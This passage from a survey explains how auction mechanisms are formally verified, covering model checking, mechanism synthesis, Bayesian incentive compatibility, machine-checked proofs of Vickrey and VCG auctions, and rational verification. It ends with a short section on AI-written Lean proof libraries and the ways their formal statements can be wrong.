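*Abstractions for Model-Checking Game-theoretic Properties of Auctions* (Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos, 2008) reports this growth in checks of the second-price auction with SPIN, a general-purpose model checker. With bids from 0 to 1,000 and 2 GB of memory, SPIN took 1.2 seconds for 100 bidders and 8.29 seconds for 600, and ran out of memory at 700. The paper describes the runs up to 600 bidders as a full check, but they used a SPIN setting that saves memory by storing only a hashed trace of each state, which can make the search skip some states. Eight seconds is also far too short to go through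 1,001⁶⁰⁰ combinations of bids one by one, so these runs are weaker evidence than a proof.

Their second approach was to reduce the problem before checking it. A bidder can bid above, at or below its value, which gives three cases. The rivals' bids can include any combination of bids above, at and below that value, provided there is at least one bid, which gives seven. All auctions of this type then fall into 3 × 7 = 21 cases, whatever the number of bidders or the range of bids:

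- If some rival bids above the bidder's value, the true bid loses and earns 0. A higher bid either also loses or wins at a loss.
- If the highest rival bid equals the value, every bid earns 0.
- If all rivals bid below the value, the true bid wins at a profit. A higher bid earns the same, and a lower one earns the same or loses the good.

SPIN checked the reduced auction in 0.31 seconds with 3.65 MB of memory. A person has to find the reduction and prove that it is sound, meaning that whatever holds in the reduced auction also holds in the real one. If the check fails, the counterexample may be an artefact of the reduction. Proof assistants can also establish results for auctions of any size.

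### Generating rules from a specification

Instead of checking existing rules, a computer can search for rules that meet a specification. Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, showed in 2022 how to do this for specifications written in the quantitative Strategy Logic without the knowledge operator. The analyst writes a formula that may cover both the course of the auction and the quality of its result, and fixes a finite list of values that quantities such as the price may take. The algorithm then works as follows:

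1. List the finitely many values that the whole formula could have, from highest to lowest.
2. Take the highest and test whether any mechanism reaches it.
3. If one does, output it. Otherwise, move on to the next value and test again.

The first mechanism found satisfies the specification as well as any mechanism can. No algorithm can carry out step 2 for every formula unless the number of available moves is fixed in advance or the agents take turns.

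One example in the paper is based on the Japanese auction, in which the price rises in steps and bidders drop out until one remains. Each bidder has two moves, accept and decline. Eight rules in the specification describe the price, the winner and the payments. The ninth requires that, for every list of types, some Nash equilibrium is individually rational and efficient. The paper includes a proof that a mechanism satisfying all nine rules exists, so the algorithm will find one. In another example, two bidders take turns in an English auction, and the algorithm maximizes the bidders' total value in the best equilibrium.

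Well-known theorems in economics show that, in some settings, no mechanism can have both an efficient equilibrium and payments that balance exactly. The algorithm can then look for the best compromise. Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2025) say in *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice* that the main benefit of this approach over classical mechanism design is that one framework covers many different problems.

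Computation time is a serious obstacle. The examples are in 3-EXPTIME, so the time can grow triple-exponentially with the length of the formula. Without the equilibrium requirement, the growth would be double-exponential. The 2022 paper describes such formulas as typically rather small, but the ninth rule for the Japanese auction has a separate clause for each list of types. With three possible values, two bidders need nine clauses and ten bidders need 59,049. The specification also requires only one good equilibrium, so the generated auction may have bad ones too.

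### Simple strategies in keyword auctions

Search engines run an auction for advertising slots every time somebody searches for a keyword, so the same advertisers bid against each other repeatedly. Under the generalized second-price rule, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second slot, and so on. Each advertiser pays the bid just below its own for each click.

Truthful bidding is not dominant under this rule. Suppose users click on the top slot in 50% of searches and on the second in 40%, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 2. If all bid truthfully, the first advertiser pays 8 per click and earns 0.5 × (10 − 8) = 1 per search. If it bid 5 instead, it would drop to the second slot, pay 2 per click and earn 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 3.2 per search.

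To study what advertisers might do instead, Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2022) combined the quantitative logic with strategies written as short lists of rules in *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions*. Their quantifiers cover only strategies up to a set complexity k, so a result that no advertiser can gain by deviating does not rule out gains from more complex strategies. Checking is PSPACE-complete even when the rules can refer to past rounds.

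One strategy they model is balanced bidding. An advertiser assumes that its rivals will repeat their bids and picks the slot that would earn it most. It then bids the price at which the next slot up would earn it the same amount. In the example, the first advertiser targets the second slot, which would earn it 3.2. It solves 0.5 × (10 − b) = 3.2 and bids 3.6. The second advertiser bids 3.2 by the same rule, and the third stays at 2. The top slot now costs the first advertiser 3.2 per click and would earn it 3.4, so it targets that slot instead. An advertiser targeting the top slot bids halfway between its value and the price, so the first advertiser bids 6.6. After that, nobody changes their bid.

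The first two advertisers pay 3.2 and 2 per click. These are the prices they would pay if everyone bid truthfully in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a strategy-proof generalisation of the second-price auction. Bidders can therefore reach the result of a truthful auction even when they don't bid their true values.

Belardinelli and colleagues express this kind of convergence as FG, "eventually always", followed by a formula for the VCG result. Balanced bidding always converges to this result with two slots, but may not with three or more, because bids can cycle. Convergence is guaranteed if advertisers use a restricted version in which they never target a slot better than their current one, or if they use ordinary balanced bidding until a combination of slots and prices repeats and then switch to the restricted version. These guarantees require every advertiser to follow the same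 strategy.

### Beliefs about rivals and mechanisms that use chance

The equilibrium formulas so far treat each list of types separately. This doesn't cause problems for strategy-proofness, since a truthful bid depends only on the bidder's own value and has to be best against every rival bid. But it lets an equilibrium bid depend on the rival's value, which a real bidder doesn't know. In Bayesian mechanism design, each bidder instead has a probability distribution over its rivals' types, called a prior, and evaluates bids by what they earn on average.

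Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each value the good at 0 or 4, with equal probability and independently of each other. They submit whole-number bids, and a coin flip breaks ties. The proposed strategy is to bid 1 if one's value is 4 and 0 if it is 0.

A bidder with value 4 who bids 1 beats a low rival and earns 3. Against a high rival it ties and earns 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. Its expected utility is

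½ × 3 + ½ × 1.5 = 2.25

A bid of 2 always wins and earns 2. Bids of 0 and 3 earn 1 each on average, and a bid of 4 earns nothing. A bidder with value 0 earns 0 by bidding 0 and would risk a loss by bidding more. Neither bidder can gain by changing strategy alone, so the strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every type of every agent does as well as it can on average, given the others' strategies.

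The calculation depends on how much the bidders know. Economists distinguish three stages:

| Stage | What is known | Expected utility in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | no types, only the prior | 1.125 |
| Interim | the bidder's own type | 2.25 with value 4, 0 with value 0 |
| Ex post | all types | for value 4: 3 against a low rival, 1.5 against a high one |

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is an interim notion, so its strategies need not form an equilibrium ex post. The strategies in the example do not, because when both bidders have value 4, either could have earned 2 instead of 1.5 by bidding 2.

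A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if truthful bidding by everyone is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, since truthful bidding has to be best only on average and only if the others are truthful too. The first-price auction in the example lacks even this weaker property, because a bidder with value 4 who bids 4 earns nothing.

### Reducing the Bayesian check to a logical formula

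Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms*, translate these notions into Probabilistic Strategy Logic, in which moves can lead to several positions with given probabilities and agents can choose their moves at random. Its key term is P_s(ψ), the probability that ψ happens when the agents follow the strategies s. The translation has four steps:

1. Give each agent a separate strategy variable for each of its types. In the example, A has one for value 4 and one for value 0.
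2. For each list of types, multiply A's utility from each possible result by the probability of that result, and add up. This gives A's ex post utility. When both bidders have value 4, it is 3 × ½ + 0 × ½ = 1.5.
3. Weight the ex post utilities by the probabilities of the rivals' types, given A's own type. This gives A's interim utility, 2.25 for value 4.
4. State that, for every agent a, every type of a and every alternative strategy, a's interim utility from the alternative is at most its interim utility from s.

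The formula from step 4 is true exactly when s is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. To check Bayesian incentive compatibility, the analyst sets s to truthful bidding.

A checker cannot list all random strategies, because a probability can be any number between 0 and 1. *Probabilistic Strategy Logic with Degrees of Observability* (2024), which extends the logic to agents with partial information, avoids this problem for memoryless strategies. Its algorithm treats the probability of each action after each observation as an unknown and turns the question into a statement about real numbers. Existing procedures can decide any such statement. *A Hyperlogic for Strategies in Stochastic Games (Extended Version)* (2025) uses a similar encoding in a related logic and extends it to strategies with a fixed amount of memory. With unlimited memory, Probabilistic Strategy Logic is undecidable.

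Mittelmann and colleagues report that, even in the memoryless case, the memory needed can grow as a triple exponential in the length of the formula and as a single exponential in the size of the system. The formula also grows quickly, because step 3 has a term for every combination of the rivals' types.

The reduction also covers randomized mechanisms. In the "buy-it-now or take-a-chance" auction, a bidder can choose to buy the good at a high fixed price. If several do, they bid against one another in a second-price auction with that price as the minimum. If nobody does, the auctioneer picks one of the highest few bidders at random, and that bidder wins if its bid reaches a lower minimum price. Economists had already shown that this auction has exactly one equilibrium in which all bidders use the same non-random strategy. In it, bidders choose the fixed price if their value is above a threshold.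 Mittelmann and colleagues show how to state this equilibrium as a formula.

They also use the logic to separate two properties of the dAGVA mechanism, named after Claude d'Aspremont, Louis-André Gérard-Varet and Kenneth Arrow. The mechanism chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each agent's payment depends on how its report affects what the others can expect to gain, and the payments add up to zero. The mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible but does not guarantee interim individual rationality. An agent that knows its own type may therefore expect to lose by participating, even though reporting honestly is its best choice if it participates.

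### When the prior is wrong

The prior appears in the expected utility formulas as fixed numbers. A checker calculates with these numbers but cannot test them against the market.

Suppose the probability of a high value in the first-price example is really 0.8 instead of 0.5. The auction rules and the strategies are the same as before, but a bidder with value 4 who bids 1 now earns

0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8

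A bid of 2 still earns 2, so the equilibrium fails. At this probability, bidding 2 is instead an equilibrium for bidders with the high value. They earn 1.2 on average, compared with 0.6 from a bid of 1 and 1 from a bid of 3.

A certificate that the original strategies are in equilibrium would therefore be correct for a prior of 0.5 but would not apply to this market. Checking the proof would not reveal the error. Even a correct prior could become wrong later, for example if a shortage made high values more common.

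One remedy is to prove the result for a range of priors. If p is the probability of a high value, a bid of 1 earns 3 − 1.5p and a bid of 2 earns 2, so the original strategies are in equilibrium whenever p is at most 2/3. A certificate with this condition would remain valid despite some error in the estimate of p, but someone would still have to show from market data that p is at most 2/3. Under the second-price rule, truthful bidding is best for every value of p, so a certificate of strategy-proofness requires no estimate of p.

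## Machine-checked proofs that a bidder can verify

The 36 comparisons showed that the second-price auction is strategy-proof only for the case of two bidders and three possible values. A model checker can check larger auctions too, but only one finite instance at a time, unless someone first proves that a result for a small model also holds for the larger ones. In a proof assistant, the number of bidders and their values can be variables, so one proof covers every auction of that type.

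Machine-checked proofs take effort to write. Kerber and colleagues used Isabelle to prove Vickrey's theorem, that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy in a second-price auction. The textbook proof they started from takes one paragraph and covers overbidding with the words "by symmetric argument", which is too vague for a computer to check. They rewrote the proof as four cases. In the table, v is the bidder's value and m is the highest rival bid.

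| Bidding v | Bidding something else | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| wins and earns v − m, at least 0 | wins | the price is still m, so it earns the same |
| wins and earns v − m, at least 0 | loses | it earns 0, which is no better |
| loses and earns 0 | wins | it pays m, which is at least v, so it earns at most 0 |
| loses and earns 0 | loses | it earns 0 again |

The argument is the same for any number of rivals and any size of bid. The Isabelle version has 404 lines, including supporting definitions.

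A computer can check a formal proof without help from anyone who understands it. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design*, therefore propose that a mechanism's designer construct the proof and send it to the participants, whose computers check it. They point out that a truthful mechanism may not work as intended if people don't believe it is truthful. In Denver and New Orleans, school officials told parents to rank schools in their true order of preference, but few of the parents whom researchers interviewed trusted the advice. In an Israeli system that matches psychology students to graduate programmes, nearly 20% of applicants obviously misrepresented their preferences, although honesty was a dominant strategy. A formal proof might not have persuaded these people either, but a software agent can run the checker itself.

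### The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to sales of several goods. Each bidder i reports a value rᵢ(o) for every possible outcome o. The auctioneer chooses the outcome o* with the highest total reported value, and each bidder pays the loss that its presence causes the others. For bidder j, this payment is

pⱼ = maxₒ Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢ(o) − Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢ(o*)

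The first term is the most the others could have had without j, and the second is what they get now.

Suppose a hall is available for a morning and an afternoon. A wants the whole day and values it at 10, B values the morning at 7, and C values the afternoon at 6. Splitting the day between B and C gives the highest total value, 13.

| Bidder | Others' best total without it | Others' total now | Payment | Utility |
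|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

If there is only one good, the winner pays the second-highest bid, as in a second-price auction.

Truthful reporting is a dominant strategy for every bidder j:

1. Fix the other bidders' reports, whatever they are, and let vⱼ(o) be j's true value for outcome o. If the auctioneer chooses o, then j's utility is vⱼ(o) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢ(o) − h, where h is the most the others could have had without j.
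2. Bidder j cannot change h, because h depends only on the others' reports.
3. So j does best if the auctioneer chooses the outcome that maximizes vⱼ(o) + Σᵢ≠ⱼ rᵢ(o).
4. If j reports truthfully, the auctioneer maximizes exactly this sum. Any other report leads to an outcome for which the sum is the same or smaller.

Step 4 fails if the auctioneer doesn't find the best outcome. Suppose the auctioneer saves time by accepting the highest bid first and then any others that still fit. With truthful bids, A gets the whole day and B earns nothing. If B reports 11 instead of 7, B gets the morning, C gets the afternoon, and B pays 10 − 6 = 4, so B earns 3 by lying. This matters in practice because finding the best outcome is NP-hard when bidders can bid on bundles, as Bai, Tadjouddine and Guo (2014) note in *Enabling Automatic Certification of Online Auctions*. The auctioneer has to do it n + 1 times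 for n bidders, once with everybody and once without each bidder.

The proof also covers only one bidder lying at a time. If B and C both report 10, they still get the hall, but each now pays 10 − 10 = 0.

### Comparing two runs

The proof compares a true report with a false one against the same rivals. These are two different runs of the auction, so a log of one run can't establish that the auction is truthful. Many logs may not be enough either. Laura Kang and David Parkes studied a verifier that monitors a mechanism's inputs and outputs. It is guaranteed to expose a mechanism that isn't strategy-proof only after it has observed every possible input.

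Properties that compare runs of a program are called relational, and most verification tools are designed for properties of a single run. Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, built a programming language for relational properties called HOARe². The programmer writes the auction as a program that computes one bidder's utility, and annotates its variables with facts about their values in two runs. Truthfulness requires three annotations:

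- type₁ = type₂: the bidder has the same true type in both runs.
- bid₁ = type₁: it bids truthfully in the first run.
- utility₁ ≥ utility₂: it earns at least as much in the first run.

Nothing restricts bid₂, so the annotations cover every possible lie. HOARe² turns them into logical formulas and passes these to automatic solvers.

In 2016, Barthe and colleagues used HOARe² to produce the first formal proof that VCG is truthful. Their program is about ten lines long and uses helper functions that add up valuations, find the best outcome and leave out one bidder. Once they had annotated the helper functions, the tool completed the proof automatically.

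### Making other algorithms truthful

Hartline, Kleinberg and Malekian published a general remedy in 2011 for algorithms that, like the shortcut in the hall example, may reward lying. Their reduction turns any algorithm for choosing outcomes into a Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism, so truthful reporting is best on average if the others are truthful too. It leaves the algorithm alone and changes its inputs. For each agent, it does the following:

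1. Draw m − 1 types at random from the prior and insert the agent's reported type at a random position among them. These m types are the replicas.
2. Draw another m types from the prior, the surrogates.
3. For each replica r and surrogate s, compute how much an agent of type r would gain on average if the algorithm received s as its report.
4. Treat the replicas as bidders and the surrogates as goods, and use VCG to match them one to one.
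5. Give the algorithm the surrogate matched to the agent's own report, and charge the agent the VCG payment.

Because VCG is truthful, the agent cannot gain by lying in step 4 if the averages in step 3 are right. Those averages assume that the other agents' inputs to the algorithm follow the prior. This assumption holds even though the reduction replaces those inputs with surrogates. A truthful agent's type comes from the same prior as the other replicas, so its position among them is no different from any other. The matching uses each surrogate exactly once, so the surrogate at a random position is a random draw from the prior.

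Barthe and colleagues wrote the reduction as an annotated program, and automatic solvers proved all but three of the resulting statements. The researchers proved two minor ones by hand in Coq. The third was that surrogates follow the prior, which they proved in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for comparing programs. They rewrote the program in stages until it only drew a type from the prior. These three statements took the most time.

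The result applies to every algorithm that anyone plugs into the reduction, but it assumes a correct prior and exact averages in step 3.

### From the proof to the auction that runs

Bai and colleagues describe how a buyer's software agent could use such a proof. The auction house publishes its rules in a machine-readable language, together with a proof of the property it claims. The agent downloads both, runs a small standalone checker for Coq proofs, and decides whether to join and how to bid. This approach is called proof-carrying code. The auctioneer does the hard work of constructing the proof, which has to be done only once.

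The unfinished system included an auction running as a web service and a partial dictionary for translating the auction's published rules into Coq. An error in that translation could make a correct proof irrelevant. The auction house could also publish one set of rules and run another.

Generating the software from the proof is one way to bring the two closer together. Kerber and colleagues did this with Marco Caminati for a version of the Vickrey auction that sells several goods. They wrote one definition close to the usual one on paper and another that spells out each computation, proved in Isabelle that the two are equivalent, and had Isabelle generate the program from the second. They proved that the auction sells only the available goods, never charges a negative price and always produces exactly one result, but they did not prove that it is truthful. Jouvelot and Gallego Arias (2022)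 proved truthfulness for three versions of VCG in mech.v, a Coq framework. They also formally linked an efficient implementation for online advertising auctions to the general mechanism.

For some properties, an outsider can check an exchange's results without seeing its software. In *Double Auctions*, Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024) studied call auctions, in which stock exchanges collect buy and sell orders and then match them at one price. The matching must be fair, meaning that an order trades only if all more competitive orders on the same side trade in full, and it must achieve the largest volume possible at a single price. They proved in Coq that any two matchings with these properties trade the same quantity for every order, though who trades with whom can differ. For example, if two buyers want 1 and 2 units and two sellers offer 1 and 2 units, several pairings are possible, but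 everyone trades in full in all of them.

A regulator can therefore run a verified program on the day's orders and compare its quantities with the exchange's. Garg and colleagues did this for one day's orders in the 100 largest stocks on a prominent exchange, and the program reported violations for three stocks. In each case, the exchange had not matched a sell order that had no minimum price. The mismatches disappeared when the researchers removed these orders, which they suspect the exchange's own system had altered.

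In *The Design and Regulation of Exchanges* (2022), Mohit Garg and Suneel Sarswat built a similar checker for continuous trading, where orders can match as they arrive. Their *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions* (2024) sped it up so that its running time for n orders grows roughly as n log n.

These checks work on logs because fairness and volume are properties of a single run. An exchange can pass them even if its auction rewards lying. In Garg and colleagues' verified call auction, for example, the last seller to be matched sets the price. If the only buyer bids 10 and the only seller would accept as little as 4, the seller receives 4 by asking for 4 but 9 by asking for 9.

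### Rules that are easy to check

Proving that an arbitrary mechanism is truthful may require new research. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, instead restrict mechanisms to a form in which a computer can always decide quickly whether they are truthful.

One example is choosing where to build a public facility along a street. Each resident reports a location and wants the facility as close to home as possible, and nobody pays. Building at the median of the reports is truthful, but building at the average is not. If residents live at 0, 0 and 3, the average is 1, and the resident at 3 can move it to 3 by reporting 9.

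Each mechanism is represented as a decision tree. Each branching point compares two reported locations, and each leaf gives the facility's location as a weighted average of the reports. For every resident and every pair of leaves, the verifier uses linear programming to look for locations at which the resident could, by misreporting, move the outcome from one leaf to the other and end up closer to the facility. If it finds none, the mechanism is truthful. A tree for the median of three reports has six leaves, so there are 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 combinations to check. The running time is polynomial in the size of the tree and the number of residents.

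The restriction can make outcomes worse. Without it, the mechanism can choose the median, which minimizes the residents' total distance from the facility. With n residents, truthful trees of polynomial size can produce a total distance about n/log n times as large in the worst case. If the mechanism is randomized, the designer can make the loss as small as they like, and no resident can gain by lying, whatever the random draws.

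Auctions designed by neural networks can also have a form that guarantees truthfulness. In this form, each bidder faces a menu of bundles and prices that doesn't depend on its own bid, and the auction gives it the option that is best for it according to that bid. Because a false bid doesn't change the menu, it can only get the bidder an equal or worse option. The second-price auction has this form, with a menu of two options. The bidder either gets the good and pays the highest rival bid, or gets nothing and pays nothing.

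*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) trains a neural network to produce menus that raise as much revenue as possible. With several bidders, the main difficulty is that two may choose the same good. Training penalizes these clashes but doesn't remove them all, so an optimization program then adjusts prices so that bidders prefer compatible options. The program works on a grid of possible values, with a safety margin based on how much the network's menus can change between grid points. The resulting auctions are exactly strategy-proof for all values, including those between grid points.

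In tests with up to 8 bidders and 10 goods, GemNet consistently earned more than a leading family of exactly strategy-proof methods. It earned slightly less than RegretNet, an earlier system whose auctions are only approximately strategy-proof.

### Proofs written by AI

AI now writes very large machine-checked proofs, so constructing them is no longer the main obstacle. Two projects from 2026, both called EconCSLib, use AI to write economics proofs in Lean, another proof assistant. In *EconCSLib*, Nikhil Garg (2026) reports a library of 986,391 lines that fully formalizes 20 research papers and includes a module on auctions. AI agents wrote the library, and Garg wrote none of the Lean code. Formalizing one paper uses about a week's quota of a $200-a-month subscription. At the provider's usage-based prices, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones would have cost roughly $16,000.

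*EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the other library, which has over 40,000 lines and includes proofs about the Vickrey auction, VCG and Myerson's revenue-maximizing auction. Human experts supervise the definitions because an AI assistant may formalize the wrong mathematical object.

The harder task is stating the right theorem. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Garg found that errors most often arise in translating a theorem into Lean, for example when the AI assumes part of what it should prove. One safeguard is to have one language model translate the Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics and another compare the result with the original paper. However, these models may make the same mistakes as the ones that wrote the Lean statement, and people have so far reviewed few of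 the statements. Reviewing them also takes expertise, and Garg admits to being unsure whether the library's definition of one standard algorithm is correct.

A theorem can be true and still have a misleading name. Suppose a library's theorem called "truthful" states only that bidding one's true value does at least as well as bidding more. It holds for the first-price auction, because a bidder who bids above its value can never make a profit. Lean would accept the proof, although bidders in that auction can gain by bidding less than their value.

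A well-stated theorem about an auction may not describe the system that runs it. Suppose a platform holds a second-price auction every week and sets each week's minimum price at the previous week's highest bid. A lone bidder values the good at 10 each week, and the first minimum is 2. If it bids 10 in the first week, it pays 2 that week and 10 the next, earning 8 in total. If it bids 3 instead, it pays 2 and then 3, earning 15. Each weekly auction is strategy-proof on its own, and a proof checker would accept a correct proof of this. A theorem that truthful bidding is best over both weeks would have to cover the code that sets the minimum price, and it would be false for this platform.

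## Properties that hold when every agent acts in its own interest

A proof of strategy-proofness shows that truthful bidding is always among a bidder's best choices, but other bids may serve the bidder just as well, so the proof doesn't establish what price the good will fetch. ATL doesn't establish the price either, because its formulas express what a coalition can force even if everyone else acts against their own interests. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, note that this requirement can be too cautious when the others have goals of their own.

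Rational verification checks a property only on runs that can occur when the agents' strategies form an equilibrium, usually a Nash equilibrium. The analyst supplies a model, a goal for each agent and the property, and can then ask:

- Does the system have an equilibrium at all?
- Does the property hold in some equilibrium?
- Does it hold in every equilibrium?

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on whether a property holds in some equilibrium. A method for deciding this can also decide whether the property holds in every equilibrium, because that is true exactly when its negation holds in none.

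In the small second-price auction, suppose A values the good at 3 and B values it at 2. Ties go to A, as before. Seven of the nine pairs of bids are Nash equilibria.

| Bids (A, B) | Winner | Price | Utility (A, B) | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | A | 1 | 2, 0 | no, B gains by bidding 2 |
| 1, 2 | B | 1 | 0, 1 | no, A gains by bidding 2 |
| 1, 3 | B | 1 | 0, 1 | yes |
| 2, 1 | A | 1 | 2, 0 | yes |
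| 2, 2 | A | 2 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 2, 3 | B | 2 | 0, 0 | yes |
| 3, 1 | A | 1 | 2, 0 | yes |
| 3, 2 | A | 2 | 1, 0 | yes |
| 3, 3 | A | 3 | 0, 0 | yes |

Suppose A values an item at 3 and B values it at 2 in a second-price auction. If both bid truthfully, the price is 2. Bids of 3 from A and 1 from B are also an equilibrium, because neither agent can gain by changing its bid, and the price is then 1. "The price is at least 2" therefore holds in some equilibria but not in all, even though the auction is strategy-proof.

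The claim "if B bids its true value, A wins" holds in every equilibrium but not in every possible round, since A loses if it bids 1 against B's 2. Ordinary model checking would reject the claim because it considers every possible round, while rational verification accepts it because it considers only equilibria.

The first-price auction with the same values has only three equilibria, and A wins in all of them. The second-price auction has seven, and B wins in two of them. So for these values, the first-price rule guarantees that the bidder who values the good most wins in every equilibrium, while the second-price rule does not, even though it is strategy-proof.

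### One known program and rational rivals

An analyst may know one agent's program but not the others'. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) calls the known agent Leader and fixes its strategy, which need not be rational. It assumes only that the other agents respond rationally to that strategy, meaning that none of them can gain by changing its own strategy alone.

Suppose B's program always bids B's true value, 2. A does best by bidding 2 or 3, so the price is 2. Suppose instead that A's program always bids A's true value, 3. B loses whatever it bids, so all three of its bids are rational, and the price can be 1, 2 or 3. A proof of truthfulness therefore determines the price only if it is about B's program.

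The known program may leave its user some freedom, as a protocol often does, so *Rational verification and checking for Nash and subgame-perfect equilibria in graph games* (2023) allows a finite description of a possibly infinite set of strategies for Leader. To check such a program, Brice merges it with the map of the game, so that Leader has no decisions left. An extra player called Demon makes any choices the program leaves open. Demon has no stake in the result, so the equilibria of the merged game include those in which Demon makes the worst permitted choices. The analyst then only has to check whether every equilibrium of the merged game gives Leader more than the required amount.

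### Searching for paths instead of strategies

The small auction has only nine pairs of bids, but a game that can go on forever has infinitely many strategies. The standard algorithm looks for paths through the game instead. For games in which agents take turns, it has two steps:

1. For every position, compute the most that the agent whose turn it is can guarantee itself if all the others try to hold it down.
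2. Search for a path that gives each agent at least the amount it could guarantee at every position where it moves.

In the kinds of game below that use this method, a path can result from a Nash equilibrium exactly when it passes this test. If an agent leaves such a path, the others respond by keeping its payoff as low as they can, so it gains nothing by leaving. If a path gives an agent less than it could guarantee itself, that agent would leave. Gutierrez and colleagues apply the same idea to games with simultaneous moves, where each agent either achieves its goal or misses it. They look for a path on which, if any losing agent changes its current move, the others can still stop it from achieving its goal.

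In one of Brice's examples, two people can sign a document, one after the other, and they earn money, say 1 each, only if both sign. At the start, the first person can guarantee only 0, because the second may refuse. Once the first has signed, the second can guarantee 1 by signing.

| Path | Payoffs | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| The first refuses | 0, 0 | passes |
| The first signs, the second refuses | 0, 0 | fails, the second could have had 1 |
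| Both sign | 1, 1 | passes |

"Both sign" therefore holds in some Nash equilibria but not in all. The equilibrium without signatures depends on the second person's plan to refuse even if the first signs, although refusing would then lower the second person's payoff by 1. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such empty threats because it requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

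To find these equilibria, Brice repeats step 1 with the restriction that agents who keep another agent's payoff low must still get what they can guarantee themselves. The second person can get 1 after the first person signs, so refusing is no longer allowed. The first person can then count on getting 1 from the start, and the only path that passes is the one where both people sign.

The guaranteed amounts rise with each repetition and eventually settle, unless agents care about their long-run average payoff, in which case the amounts may keep rising forever. In one of Brice's games, they go 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2 without reaching it. Brice's algorithm for such games guesses the limits and then verifies them, which is possible because the limits are never too long to write down.

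### How hard rational verification is

Brice's complexity results concern deciding whether a known finite-state program earns its owner more than a given amount against every rational response. They cover games that never end, in which agents take turns, see everything and do not choose at random.

| What the agents want | Responses in Nash equilibrium | Responses in subgame-perfect equilibrium |
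|---|---|---|
| Certain events to keep happening, in order of priority | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| The highest long-run average | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| The highest total, with later gains counting for less | no known algorithm | no known algorithm |
| Never to run out of a resource | undecidable | undecidable |

For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but finding one may take very long.

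When later gains count for less, checking a guarantee is at least as hard as deciding whether an endless sequence made up of two given amounts can add up to exactly a given total at a given discount rate. When Brice wrote, nobody had found an algorithm for deciding this or shown that none exists. Brice gives a procedure that eventually confirms any true guarantee but may run forever on a false one.

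When agents must never run out of a resource, a procedure can find a counterexample to a claimed guarantee about Nash equilibria whenever one exists, but no procedure can confirm every true guarantee.

The two hardest cases in the table are the most like commercial agents, since firms discount later profits and advertisers have budgets. But the difficulties come from games that never end, so they don't arise in an auction with a fixed last round and finitely many bids.

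Gutierrez and colleagues study games with simultaneous moves. If the agents' goals and the property being checked can be any formulas of linear temporal logic, a standard language for properties of runs, then checking whether the property holds when every agent acts in its own interest is 2EXPTIME-complete. Ordinary model checking of such formulas needs only polynomial memory. The problem is much easier if the goals and the property all have the form "if these things keep happening, then those things keep happening", for example "if buyers keep making offers, the seller keeps answering". It then takes polynomial time for any fixed number of agents.

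These results assume that agents see everything. When agents have only partial information, rational verification is undecidable in general, which seriously limits its use for bidders with private values.

*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) considers games with a fixed number of rounds, in which both the moves and their results may be random. Each agent wants to maximize its probability of reaching certain positions. Given the agents' strategies as finite-state programs, the task is to check whether they form an equilibrium. Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium requires only polynomial memory, but checking for a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete, so it can take exponential time.

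Subgame-perfect equilibrium is easier to check than Nash equilibrium, even though it is the stricter requirement. With a fixed number of rounds, strategies are subgame-perfect exactly when no agent can gain by changing a single move in any situation, and a computer can test each situation separately. A Nash equilibrium permits bad moves in situations that never arise, so the computer has to find each agent's best alternative strategy as a whole. Rajasekaran and Vardi attribute the difference in difficulty to steps in the Nash check that a computer cannot run in parallel.

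### When no rational response exists

If a game has no equilibrium, every claim about all of its equilibria is true. Suppose agent 1 wants their moves to match and agent 2 wants them to differ. Whatever they choose, the loser could win by switching, so there is no equilibrium without random choices. A checker would confirm both that the moves match in every equilibrium and that they differ in every equilibrium.

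Brice objects that, in the version with Leader, a program could pass the check because it leaves the other agents with no rational response at all, and calls this the "temptation of chaos". In the following game, which works like Brice's example, two agents take turns, and the one whose turn it is can stop or wait. The numbers are long-run averages.

| Result | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
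| The first agent stops | 1 | 1 |
| The second agent stops | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody ever stops | 0 | 3 |

If the second agent is going to stop, the first does better to wait. But if the first always waits, the second does better never to stop. The first should then stop, to get 1 instead of 0. If the first is going to stop, though, the second does better to stop earlier. For every pair of strategies, there is some history after which one agent would do better by changing its strategy, so the game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium.

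Now add Leader, who never moves and always earns 0. The claim "Leader earns more than 1 against every subgame-perfect response" comes out true.

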